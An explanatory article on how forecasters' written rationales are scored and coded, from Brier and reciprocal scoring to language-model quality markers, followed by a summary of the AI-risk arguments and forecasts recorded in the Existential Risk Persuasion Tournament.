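# Written forecaster rationales in tournaments on existential risk

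## What a forecaster's rationale is and why it matters for AI risk

A rationale is a forecaster's written explanation of how they arrived at a probability. It may be a single line ("nothing like this has happened before") or several pages with sources. Forecasters have written many rationales about whether artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity. Much of this writing comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. More comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the same institute has repeated since June 2025. The probabilities in these collections differ widely, and nobody can yet check them against events, so the reasons behind them matter a great deal.

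### Tournaments and the Brier score

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people assign probabilities to events that might happen soon. The organisers word each question so that its answer will be beyond dispute by a set date, then compare the probabilities with the outcomes. Public platforms have adopted the format. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, for instance, describes themed sets of questions, each with a leaderboard that ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd.

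IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the best-known tournaments to help analysts give better probabilities on geopolitical questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won them, partly by finding the most accurate participants, who became known as superforecasters, and working with them further. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival research teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock is describing his own team's results, though IARPA oversaw the scoring.

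The error score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Some versions double the figure, so that the scale runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gives 80% to a ceasefire by June scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The rule is useful because forecasters get their best expected score by honestly reporting what they believe. If she believes 80%, reporting 80% gives her an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting either 100% or 60% would raise it to 0.20.

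One good score is weak evidence of skill, since anyone can get lucky on a single question about, say, a ceasefire. Luck averages out over hundreds of questions, so a forecaster's record gives readers some reason to trust the next forecast without knowing the reasoning behind it.

### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

None of these methods works for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, because nobody would be left to score a "yes", and a "no" can't be confirmed until 2100, when most of the people who answered in 2022 will be dead. The delay may also make the forecasts worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) report in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that in Tetlock's earliest tournaments, accuracy fell fastest among experts who had one big theory and were making five-year forecasts in their own field. Tetlock's explanation was that feedback was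 slow, and people who won't learn for years whether they were right feel freer to follow their theory instead of the data.

Another limitation is that a superforecaster's record, though real evidence of skill, comes from questions about events less rare than existential catastrophes. IARPA's question writers aimed for events that looked between 10% and 90% likely, because those questions separate good forecasters from bad ones. The statistician Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argued that superforecasting is useless for extreme risks. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues conceded that the programme never aimed at such risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect its methods to help less as events get rarer. They added that neither side knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping, because no one had tested it.

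Researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts sooner, and the leading candidate is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two separate teams and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. The organisers can calculate that median within days, however far off the question's date is.

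The paper uses an example to show why forecasters in such a game might try to find the truth. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a prize if their answers match. If they all settle on the same answer, whichever it is, none of them gains by changing. Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, and that everyone expects such work to lead to the same answer. Then 500 million is the only answer on which all three can expect to match, so Bob and Charlie do the work as well.

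Reciprocal scoring did well in a trial on questions that resolved quickly. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, for the end of that month. The Brier group could win money for a good Brier-type score, the reciprocal group could win money for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a plain lottery. On the main measure, where a lower number means a smaller error, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a fuller measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61). This is decent evidence that people will do honest work to match careful peers. But the forecasts looked less than four weeks ahead, and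 participants could look up recent values, such as the previous week's oil price.

Strictly speaking, reciprocal scoring rewards agreement with the other team. A forecaster who thinks the chance of AI extinction is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 3% has an incentive to report 3%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that people with proven records have little reason to think one another biased, and that a useful fact rarely stays private in large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding such a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works well for a missed newspaper article, but less well for AI extinction, where forecasters mostly know the same facts and disagree about what follows from them, and where a whole team can share a mistake. Karger and colleagues also worry about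 laziness, and one of their remedies is to have outside judges rate the written rationales for creativity, logical rigour and factual accuracy.

A reader who sees "3% by 2100" can ask how the forecaster did on other questions and how close the number is to other people's forecasts, but has to read the forecaster's reasons to learn anything about AI. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made a similar point about government in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that a policymaker can hardly act on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, but can act on an analyst's account of the mechanisms at work.

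### How reasons ought to add up

Probability theory has a standard rule for how a reason should change a probability. The forecaster multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, then learns something three times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 99, or about 8%.

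Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and, with natural logarithms, about −4.6 at 1%. Each finding in the example adds 1.1. The scale suits small risks because it shows how much evidence a change in probability represents. An increase of one percentage point adds 0.04 to the log-odds when it starts from 50%, but 0.7 when it starts from 1%.

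By the same arithmetic, even the outcome in 2100 will be weak evidence of which forecaster was better. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10% and another at 1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so survival favours the second by a ratio of 1.1. A judge who began with no preference between them would end up about 52% in favour of the lower forecast. A few hundred ceasefire questions provide much stronger evidence.

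In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the requirement of total evidence, which says that a probability estimate should use all the relevant evidence a person has. *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, explains that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is a fair guide to a person's betting only when that condition is met. The requirement exists because correct arithmetic on only part of the evidence can give almost any answer. A forecaster who counts the rapid progress of AI systems but leaves out everything she knows about how institutions respond to danger will get a high number even if her calculations are correct.

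The requirement concerns what a forecaster should take into account and does not oblige anyone to write it all down. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, doubted that people ordinarily could. He observed that we constantly estimate probabilities, as when forecasting the weather, without listing the evidence behind the estimate, and that much of the judgment in walking upstairs or catching a ball is not even conscious.

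This leaves a puzzle about every rationale. Imagine a forecaster who says she started from 1%, gives two arguments for worry, says that each of them tripled the odds, and ends at 3%. By the rule above she should be at 8%. Perhaps her two arguments overlap, so that the second adds nothing to the first. Perhaps she also has some reason for calm, about as strong as one of the arguments, that she did not think worth typing. Or perhaps neither argument moved her much and she chose them because she expected readers to find them interesting. A rationale can be a record of the forecaster's evidence, a selection from it, or a case made to other people, and the text alone will often not settle which. (People are also imperfect witnesses to their own reasoning, even when they are trying to be complete.)

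### The proposal to reward explanations

Three months before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues argued in a 2022 proposal that tournaments on existential risk should reward explanations, which earlier tournaments had neglected, as well as accuracy. A forecast of "42%" with no explanation doesn't satisfy people who have to act on it. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, because a forecaster can be right with a bad theory, or wrong with a theory that had the main causes correct. They therefore proposed what they called a hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament, in which each team offers explanations meant to change the other team's forecasts and earns credit only if those forecasts change in the right direction.

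They gave a formula. For each reader of a rationale, take the reader's squared error before reading and subtract the squared error after reading. Then average over all the readers:

persuasiveness = average of [(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²]

Here p is the reader's first probability, Δ is the change after reading, and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. If a reader goes from 30% to 50% and the event happens, the rationale earns 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. If the event does not happen, the rationale loses 0.16 because it made the reader's forecast less accurate. A team therefore loses points if it persuades its opponents to make a worse forecast. The scoring rule was intended to discourage anyone from, say, pushing a frightening climate story to build support for a carbon tax.

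The measure is clever, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI risk. It depends on the audience, so a sound rationale scores zero if it tells readers what they already believe. More seriously, calculating it requires the outcome, y. We have no y for extinction by 2100, so the measure can't detect eloquent but empty rationales where the stakes are highest.

The proposal addresses this by tying distant questions to near ones. Teams would draw up trees of conditional questions. One example runs from whether AI scores above 70% on a software engineering test by 2030, through whether the world economy grows by more than 15% a year by 2045, to whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. A question belongs in the tree if forecasters would give clearly different probabilities of the final event depending on the answer, and if they roughly agree once the answer is known. The proposal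 combines these criteria in a ratio, the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by the typical spread of forecasts within a branch. A question about the 2030 baseball World Series scores near zero, while one about a test of AI ability may score high, and it resolves early enough for someone to learn from it.

They also note that questions about dramatic events can be of little use when the events are very unlikely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so improbable that forecasters will almost never get to use the answer. Small naval clashes in the South China Sea are far more likely but barely change the risk. The questions worth asking are about events that have both a fair chance of happening and a likelihood ratio well away from 1.

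To sketch the benefits, Karger and colleagues supposed that persuasive rationales would make a chosen policy 1.25 times as effective at reducing risk, though they called such figures guesswork. They were equally tentative about who would write the best explanations. They bet on forecasting skill for accuracy but thought a variety of viewpoints might matter more for persuasive explanations.

### Tracing, judging and persuading

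People want at least three distinct things from a rationale. A reader may want to know what actually led the forecaster to a number such as 3%. A researcher may want to judge the quality of the reasoning, regardless of the forecast. A tournament organiser, or the forecaster, may want the text to persuade someone else.

Suppose a forecaster writes, "I took the group's median and halved it, because the others seem too alarmed." This rationale is about as good as any for tracing the forecast, because readers can see where the number came from and that it reflects almost no independent evidence about AI. But a judge of reasoning would rate it poorly, and it would persuade nobody. Now suppose she gets her number the same way but writes three well-sourced paragraphs on the history of technology panics. The judge would rate this rationale well, and some readers would lower their own forecasts, but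 it would be less useful for tracing the number because it omits the step that produced it.

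## How rationales are coded, and whether good ones go with accurate forecasts

Testing whether well-reasoned forecasts tend to be accurate requires many rationales about questions whose answers are now known. One of the largest collections comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015 that Tetlock's team won. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) count 424,764 rationales on 498 ACE questions about world politics, economics and security. The questions stayed open for weeks or months, so ACE can show how explanations relate to accuracy over short periods, but it is harder to tell how much of that applies to a forecast about AI in 2100.

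### Labels for arguments and labels for reasoning

Researchers turn rationales into data by coding them, which means reading and labeling each passage. Some labels are argument categories, which identify the argument in a passage, such as "Advanced AI will not arrive in time." The written arguments about AI in the XPT fit naturally into such categories. Researchers can also use quality markers, which describe the reasoning in a passage, whatever its subject.

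A later IARPA tournament, for example, asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's habit of demanding attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. A coder using argument categories might file these under "the leader's motives" and "past launches". A coder using quality markers would record that only the second forecaster refers to a comparison class, a set of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. A forecaster who pointed out that most past predictions of human-level AI came too early would get the same quality marker, even though the subject is different.

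Rationales that make the same argument can also differ in quality. "AI won't get there by 2100, no chance" belongs in the same argument category as a careful survey of failed predictions. Counting categories therefore shows which considerations forecasters had in mind, but not how well they handled them. Quality markers apply to any subject, so researchers can test whether they go with accurate forecasts about missile launches, then ask whether the result also holds for AI.

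### Whether two coders agree

Labels are not much use if each reader applies them differently, so researchers usually write a codebook that defines each label and often gives examples and rules for borderline cases. Two coders then label the same passages separately, and the researchers compare the results.

The simple percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two coders go through 100 passages, and each applies the label "uses a base rate" to 20 of them. They both apply it to 13 passages and both withhold it from 73, so they agree on 86. That sounds good, but two coders who handed out their 20 labels at random would agree on about 68. Both would apply the label with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would withhold it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

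κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the usual convention, 0.56 is moderate. Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare labels, because two coders who each applied a label to a random 2% of passages would still agree on about 96% of passages.

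Kappa measures only how consistently coders classify rationales. Two coders could agree perfectly on which rationales exceed a hundred words, but their agreement wouldn't show whether those rationales accompany more accurate forecasts.

### From counting words to finding base rates

Hand-coding tens of thousands of rationales is slow and expensive, so early studies used software to count words. The best-known program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), scores a text on more than 90 categories. Words like "maybe" and "perhaps" raise its tentativeness score, while "did" and "ago" raise its score for attention to the past. Another tool rates complexity from 1 to 7. It distinguishes dialectical complexity, where a writer weighs conflicting considerations and often uses words like "however", from elaborative complexity, where a writer gives many reasons for one side and often uses words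 like "moreover".

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to detect whether a rationale uses a comparison class. They took 100 questions from the 2019 tournament and chose two rationales on each, one with a comparison class and one without. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, on the words that best separated the two groups, including "year", "last", "average" and "between". Taking both rationales from the same question made it harder for the model to succeed by learning topics. The model gives any rationale a score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that it contains a comparison class.

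In ACE, a forecaster's average comparison-class score from the model correlated with accuracy at .32, the highest of any feature tested, and dialectical complexity correlated at .28. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so .32 corresponds to about 10%. Among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, the correlations were weaker, at .18 for comparison classes and .20 for dialectical complexity.

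In ACE's fourth year, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at .15, compared with .33 for the model's coding of their rationales, and the two measures correlated with each other at only .29. Forecasters may have misremembered what they had done, or used a looser definition of "comparison class" than the model's.

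In the same year, Tetlock's team randomly assigned some forecasters to "process accountability", in which judges assessed how closely their rationales followed the training checklist rather than how accurate their forecasts were. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to a rationale, more than training (16) or working in a team (9). After they adjusted for length, it raised the comparison-class score about as much as training or teamwork did. But it improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for teamwork. A tournament that pays for well-written rationales may therefore get rationales that score better, with little gain in accuracy.

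### Sixty markers and a language model

Researchers have to build a new word-based classifier for each reasoning pattern, but a large language model can search for a pattern using a plain description of it. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues used this ability to develop Explanation Quality Markers, a set of sixty patterns drawn from research on judgment and forecasting.

The researchers first discarded most of the ACE text. Many entries were stock phrases from a menu, such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times. They kept only each forecaster's first rationale on a question, and only if it had at least ten words and concerned a yes-or-no question. This left 55,463 rationales, each paired with a forecast, on 368 questions. Even these are short, with a median of 35 words, probably in part because of time pressure. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*,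 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that tournaments need 30 or more questions to identify the best forecasters statistically, and few people can spend ten hours on each.

Each marker has a short plain-English description. For instance, "Simplification Bias" applies when a forecaster reduces a complex situation to a simplistic view, and "Timing" applies when a forecaster considers the time left before the question closes. The researchers recorded in advance whether they expected each marker to go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither.

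They then gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the question, its resolution rules, the date, the forecaster's probability, the rationale and all sixty descriptions. The model scored each marker 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence, without worked examples or a detailed codebook. Scoring the whole archive cost about $400. In one rationale, a forecaster who on 20 December 2013 gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year wrote that time was running out and that Kim had not yet signalled willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. The point about time running out is a plain example of "Timing".

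The researchers dropped ten markers that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. These included breaking a problem into parts and estimating each, and assessing whether a source is credible, both of which sound like basic good practice. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%.

The next step combined the remaining fifty markers into one score, using a method called LASSO. It chooses a weight b for each marker so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

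Σ (accuracy − b₀ − Σ bⱼ × markerⱼ)² + λ Σ |bⱼ|

The first part is the prediction error, added up over all rationales. The second is a penalty, set by λ, on every nonzero weight, so a marker that adds little ends up with a weight of exactly zero. Of the fifty markers, 19 had nonzero weights when the target was the accuracy of single forecasts. To avoid testing the weights on the data used to fit them, the researchers divided the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four, scored the rationales in the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every group.

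They measured the accuracy of a single forecast against the "local crowd", the median of the eleven most recent forecasts by different people:

accuracy = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (own forecast − outcome)²

A positive number means that the forecaster beat the crowd. Suppose the crowd stood at 10% when the North Korea forecaster said 2%. If the talks do not resume, the result is 0.0100 − 0.0004 = 0.0096, slightly better than the crowd. If they do resume, it is 0.8100 − 0.9604 = −0.15. Comparing forecasters with the crowd keeps them from looking good just because they chose easy questions. In the actual data, 43% of forecasts beat the local crowd and 48% did worse.

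The researchers used a second measure for people, which was how many standard deviations above or below the mean each person scored on each question, averaged over a season. They included only people with usable rationales on at least ten questions, which gave 1,770 combinations of forecaster and season.

### What the scores predict

The markers did clearly better than the older methods, a set of 122 features that included LIWC, the complexity scores and the comparison-class model. The table gives the correlations with accuracy that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues report, including two comparisons with human readers. Team Dynamics is a separate forecasting study from 2025.

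| Rationales | Method | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, main sample | Sixty markers | .19 | .51 |
| ACE, main sample | Older text methods | .06 | .39 |
| ACE, rated by readers | Sixty markers | .23 | .50 |
| ACE, rated by readers | Readers' ratings | .07 | .40 |
| Team Dynamics | Sixty markers | .16 | .46 |
| Team Dynamics | Readers' ratings | .19 | .33 |

A correlation of .19 is small. If both measures followed bell curves, which they do only roughly, the better-scoring of two random rationales would come with the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time. The correlation of .51 for forecasters would correspond to about 67%. Much of the difference between the two correlations is due to luck, which averages out over many questions.

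A good rationale can also accompany an inaccurate forecast. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, an interview about a small in-house tournament, the top accuracy score and the best rationale of the final month came from different people. Chris Adams, who wrote the rationale, says he sometimes held the right view but gave it too little weight, which hurt his Brier score.

At the forecaster level, 36 markers had a clearly significant correlation with accuracy, and 34 of those correlations were in the direction the researchers had predicted. Gut feelings, confirmation bias and oversimplification went with worse forecasts, and concrete, factual reasoning went with better ones. One of the two exceptions was "Wallowing in Uncertainty", which marks forecasters lamenting that a situation is too complex to predict. The researchers expected it to go with worse forecasts, but it correlated positively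 with accuracy, at .12.

The marker with the largest positive weight was agreement between the rationale and the forecast, meaning that the probability fits the outcome and the degree of doubt in the text. GPT-4o could see the probability, so part of the composite score reflects that number and its fit with the text. Someone who read only the text could not reproduce that part of the score.

The score identifies weak forecasts better than excellent ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. Average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, then by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. The pattern was similar for forecasters, though their accuracy kept rising further up the scale. It seems that a rationale can be visibly careless in many ways, and that forecasters with anything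 from average to outstanding judgment can write a careful one.

A forecaster's track record, when available, is still better evidence than the markers. From one ACE season to the next, past accuracy correlated with later accuracy at .70, compared with .55 for the markers. For single forecasts, the markers did slightly better, at .16 compared with .13 for past accuracy, and they require only one rationale and no track record. But when the researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept only those with the best-scoring rationales, the combined forecast barely improved. Choosing forecasters by their average marker score worked better.

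Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales as GPT-4o, and the two models agreed 82% of the time on whether a marker was present, a respectable result (kappa = .56). However, the scores depended heavily on presenting the markers together. When GPT-4o scored 500 rationales one marker at a time, only about 60% of its scores matched the originals, and it found a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497 of the 500. Including the opposite label on the same list had apparently kept it from marking nearly everything as present, a mistake that a human coder with a decent codebook would presumably not make.

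The correlations also do not show that the markers cause accuracy. ACE randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received it with 199 who did not, and the trained group scored higher on five markers, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts. The two groups' accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 against −0.13, so rationales can improve on these markers without the forecasts changing much. This does not mean that training is useless, since the earlier analysis by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, with a larger and differently chosen sample, did find a modest benefit.

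### What readers reward

Most people who receive a forecast judge its rationale by reading it. ACE is a good test of how well this works, because in the final season the organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform. These forecasters, who had already forecast the same questions, rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5, based on the training checklist, without seeing the tip-writer's probability.

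The readers' average ratings correlated with the accuracy of the writer's forecast at just .07. The readers strongly favored longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated with its rating at .62 but had almost no relation to accuracy. Extreme confidence had almost no influence on ratings, although it was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast when the researchers predicted accuracy from all the markers together. The readers also agreed little with one another, with an average kappa of .24.

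The comparison with the markers is somewhat unfair to the readers, because only GPT-4o saw the probabilities. GPT-4o also answered sixty narrow questions, which are easier to answer consistently than one broad question about usefulness. At the forecaster level, the markers' lead over the ratings (.50 against .40) is based on only 141 people and could be due to chance.

After rating a tip, readers could revise their own forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues did not analyse whether they did, but Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues had already studied this in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (2017). For 8,498 tips, they recorded the average rating, how often readers changed their forecasts afterwards, and whether those changes made the forecasts more accurate. The last measure resembles the persuasiveness formula that Karger and colleagues proposed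 five years later, but is simpler.

Forecasters revised more often after reading highly rated tips, with a correlation of .45 between ratings and the rate of revision. But ratings had essentially no correlation (.01) with whether the revisions helped. Some of that weakness is noise, because many tips led to only one revision. Noise can't fully explain it, though, since a model that Schwartz and colleagues built from the language of the tips predicted the benefit with a correlation of .21 on tips with more than three revisions, compared with .02 for length alone. Highly rated tips typically contained news articles and quotations, while tips that improved forecasts contained more words like "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions like "though" and "whereas". Those words suggest that the writer was weighing competing considerations, which fits the earlier finding about dialectical complexity.

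In Team Dynamics, the 2025 study in the table, participants made numerical forecasts on 24 questions and then rated one another's rationales for helpfulness. The researchers applied the weights from ACE without refitting them, and these did almost as well as before. GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the ACE questions, which could have biased its coding towards rationales that turned out to be right. That could not have happened in Team Dynamics, because the training data ended in October 2023 and the questions resolved in the summer of 2025. On single forecasts, however, the readers did slightly better than the markers this time (.19 against .16), though their ratings still followed length closely (.53). The markers therefore beat human readers at judging single rationales only in ACE, but they were better at judging forecasters in both studies.

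### From a few months to a century

Some of these findings should carry over to AI. Readers in two studies a decade apart favored longer rationales, even though they had different instructions, and there is no obvious reason they would be more discerning about AI risk. A very low marker score is probably still a bad sign, because a forecaster who cites a gut feeling, calls the outcome certain and then enters 40% is reasoning poorly whatever the subject.

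High scores are much harder to interpret, because the weights come from questions that closed within months. "Timing" has one of the largest positive weights for forecasters, presumably because an event that hasn't happened by the time its deadline is near usually won't happen before the deadline. Paying attention to timing in this way helps little with questions about 2100. The composite also subtracts points for abstract reasoning and for words like "could" and "might", which are hard to avoid when writing about AI systems decades away. A rationale might therefore score badly because of its topic, even if the reasoning is as good as the topic allows.

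Markers also can't settle which base rate a forecaster should use. One forecaster might count how often past warnings of man-made catastrophe came true, and another how often AI systems passed a test earlier than experts expected. Both could earn full marks for statistical reasoning, but they would reach very different conclusions about AI, and much of their disagreement is about which comparison class to use.

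Existential-risk forecasts also involve very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives AI extinction 0.1%, another gives it 3%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores differ by 0.0009, about a hundredth of the difference in accuracy between the lowest and third-lowest groups of ACE forecasts. But on the log-odds scale, the two forecasters are about as far apart as 10% and 77%. The markers were trained to predict the large errors that dominate a squared score, so ACE provides little reason to think that they can distinguish a well-founded 0.1% from a well-founded 3%.

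The higher correlations, around .5, come from averaging at least ten rationales by the same person. For a single rationale, such as one long one about AI extinction, the correlation is .19. In the XPT, much of the text consists of team rationales, which summarize members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. The marker with the largest weight, agreement between a rationale and its forecast, has no clear meaning for a document that covers many people's forecasts. Argument categories suit these summaries better, since they were written to record who argued what.

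## The arguments about AI recorded in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT produced more than five million words of reasoning, deliberation and synthesis, according to Avital Morris's account of the Forecasting Research Institute's plans after the tournament. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, summarized the part about AI risk in six categories of argument, illustrated with quotations from nine teams. Her summary is a good guide to what people argued, but a poor one for judging how many of them believed it or which arguments led to their forecasts.

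### How the teams came to write rationales

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's post swaps the two figures, but its table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80.) According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), most of the experts worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. About 30 of the experts answered as domain experts on AI.

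Participants went through four stages. They first made individual forecasts. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of argument. Finally, everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

The organisers asked forecasters for detailed reasons and gave prizes for good ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, they also tested bonus payments for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. For forecasts about years after 2030, they relied on reciprocal scoring. They hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Karger, Rosenberg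 and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups did not converge.

Each team also wrote a rationale, something like the minutes of a meeting. A sentence in it may express one member's firm belief or a view that most of the team thought silly.

Conditions in the tournament weren't ideal for recording arguments carefully. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the discussion was too thin because it covered 59 questions, and that the organisers asked each person to work on at least 15. Another participant, commenting under the institute's announcement, found other people's notes hard to read and thought they had often written them hastily. A third said that only about one in three members of their group joined the discussion. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%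 of the superforecasters. The later team rationales therefore probably lean towards the views of the superforecasters and of the participants who kept writing.

### The forecasts behind the arguments

Hadshar gives these medians for the two AI questions. AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction includes cases where the population falls below 5,000.

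| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability by 2100 was about six times the superforecasters' for an AI catastrophe and eight times for extinction from AI. Individuals differed far more. One participant, commenting under Hadshar's post, had put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%.

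The forecasters who best predicted everyone else's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk than their peers. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. Anyone who trusts reciprocal scoring will see this as support for the lower estimates. But Hadshar warns that superforecasters scored better overall only because they were good at predicting one another. They are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

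About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement, so recruitment could explain some of the gap between the groups, regardless of the quality of the arguments.

### When advanced AI arrives

Hadshar's first category covers whether sufficiently advanced AI will exist in time to do the damage. The teams mostly discussed this in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do every kind of intellectual work that people do.

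Five of the nine teams recorded the view that making current models bigger will not produce AGI, and that a new method must be found first. Team 337 wrote that "the current AI research is a dead end for AGI". Team 340 added that nobody can say when a scientific breakthrough will come. Hadshar's companion post on timelines quotes more developed versions of these arguments. Team 343 observed that the early part of an S-shaped curve can look exponential, and that nobody on such a curve can tell where it will bend. Team 341 argued that most human behaviour does not yet exist in digital form, so AI cannot be trained on it. The team also expected hackers, criminals and hostile states to attack AI systems and set development back.

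Forecasters who expected AGI sooner pointed to recent progress. Team 339 saw "no clear signs of it slowing down anytime soon". Team 344 cited the recent systems PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen, and argued that most machine learning researchers ten years earlier would have thought their abilities very unlikely by 2022. Team 336 thought that quantum computers might keep computing power growing exponentially.

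Both sides also cited past predictions. Team 336 recalled bold claims by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that had not come true, while team 343 noted that AI often passed specific tests earlier than experts expected. Both can be right, since people may overestimate progress toward AGI while underestimating progress on specific tests. The record alone does not show which error matters more for forecasts about 2100. Team 343 itself warned that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI".

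The forecasts reflect this disagreement. Participants predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Participants also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while the five AI experts who answered gave 9% and 46%.

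A survey after the tournament asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI had arrived by 2070, which makes it possible to estimate how much timing matters to the risk. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% without that assumption to 1% with it, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

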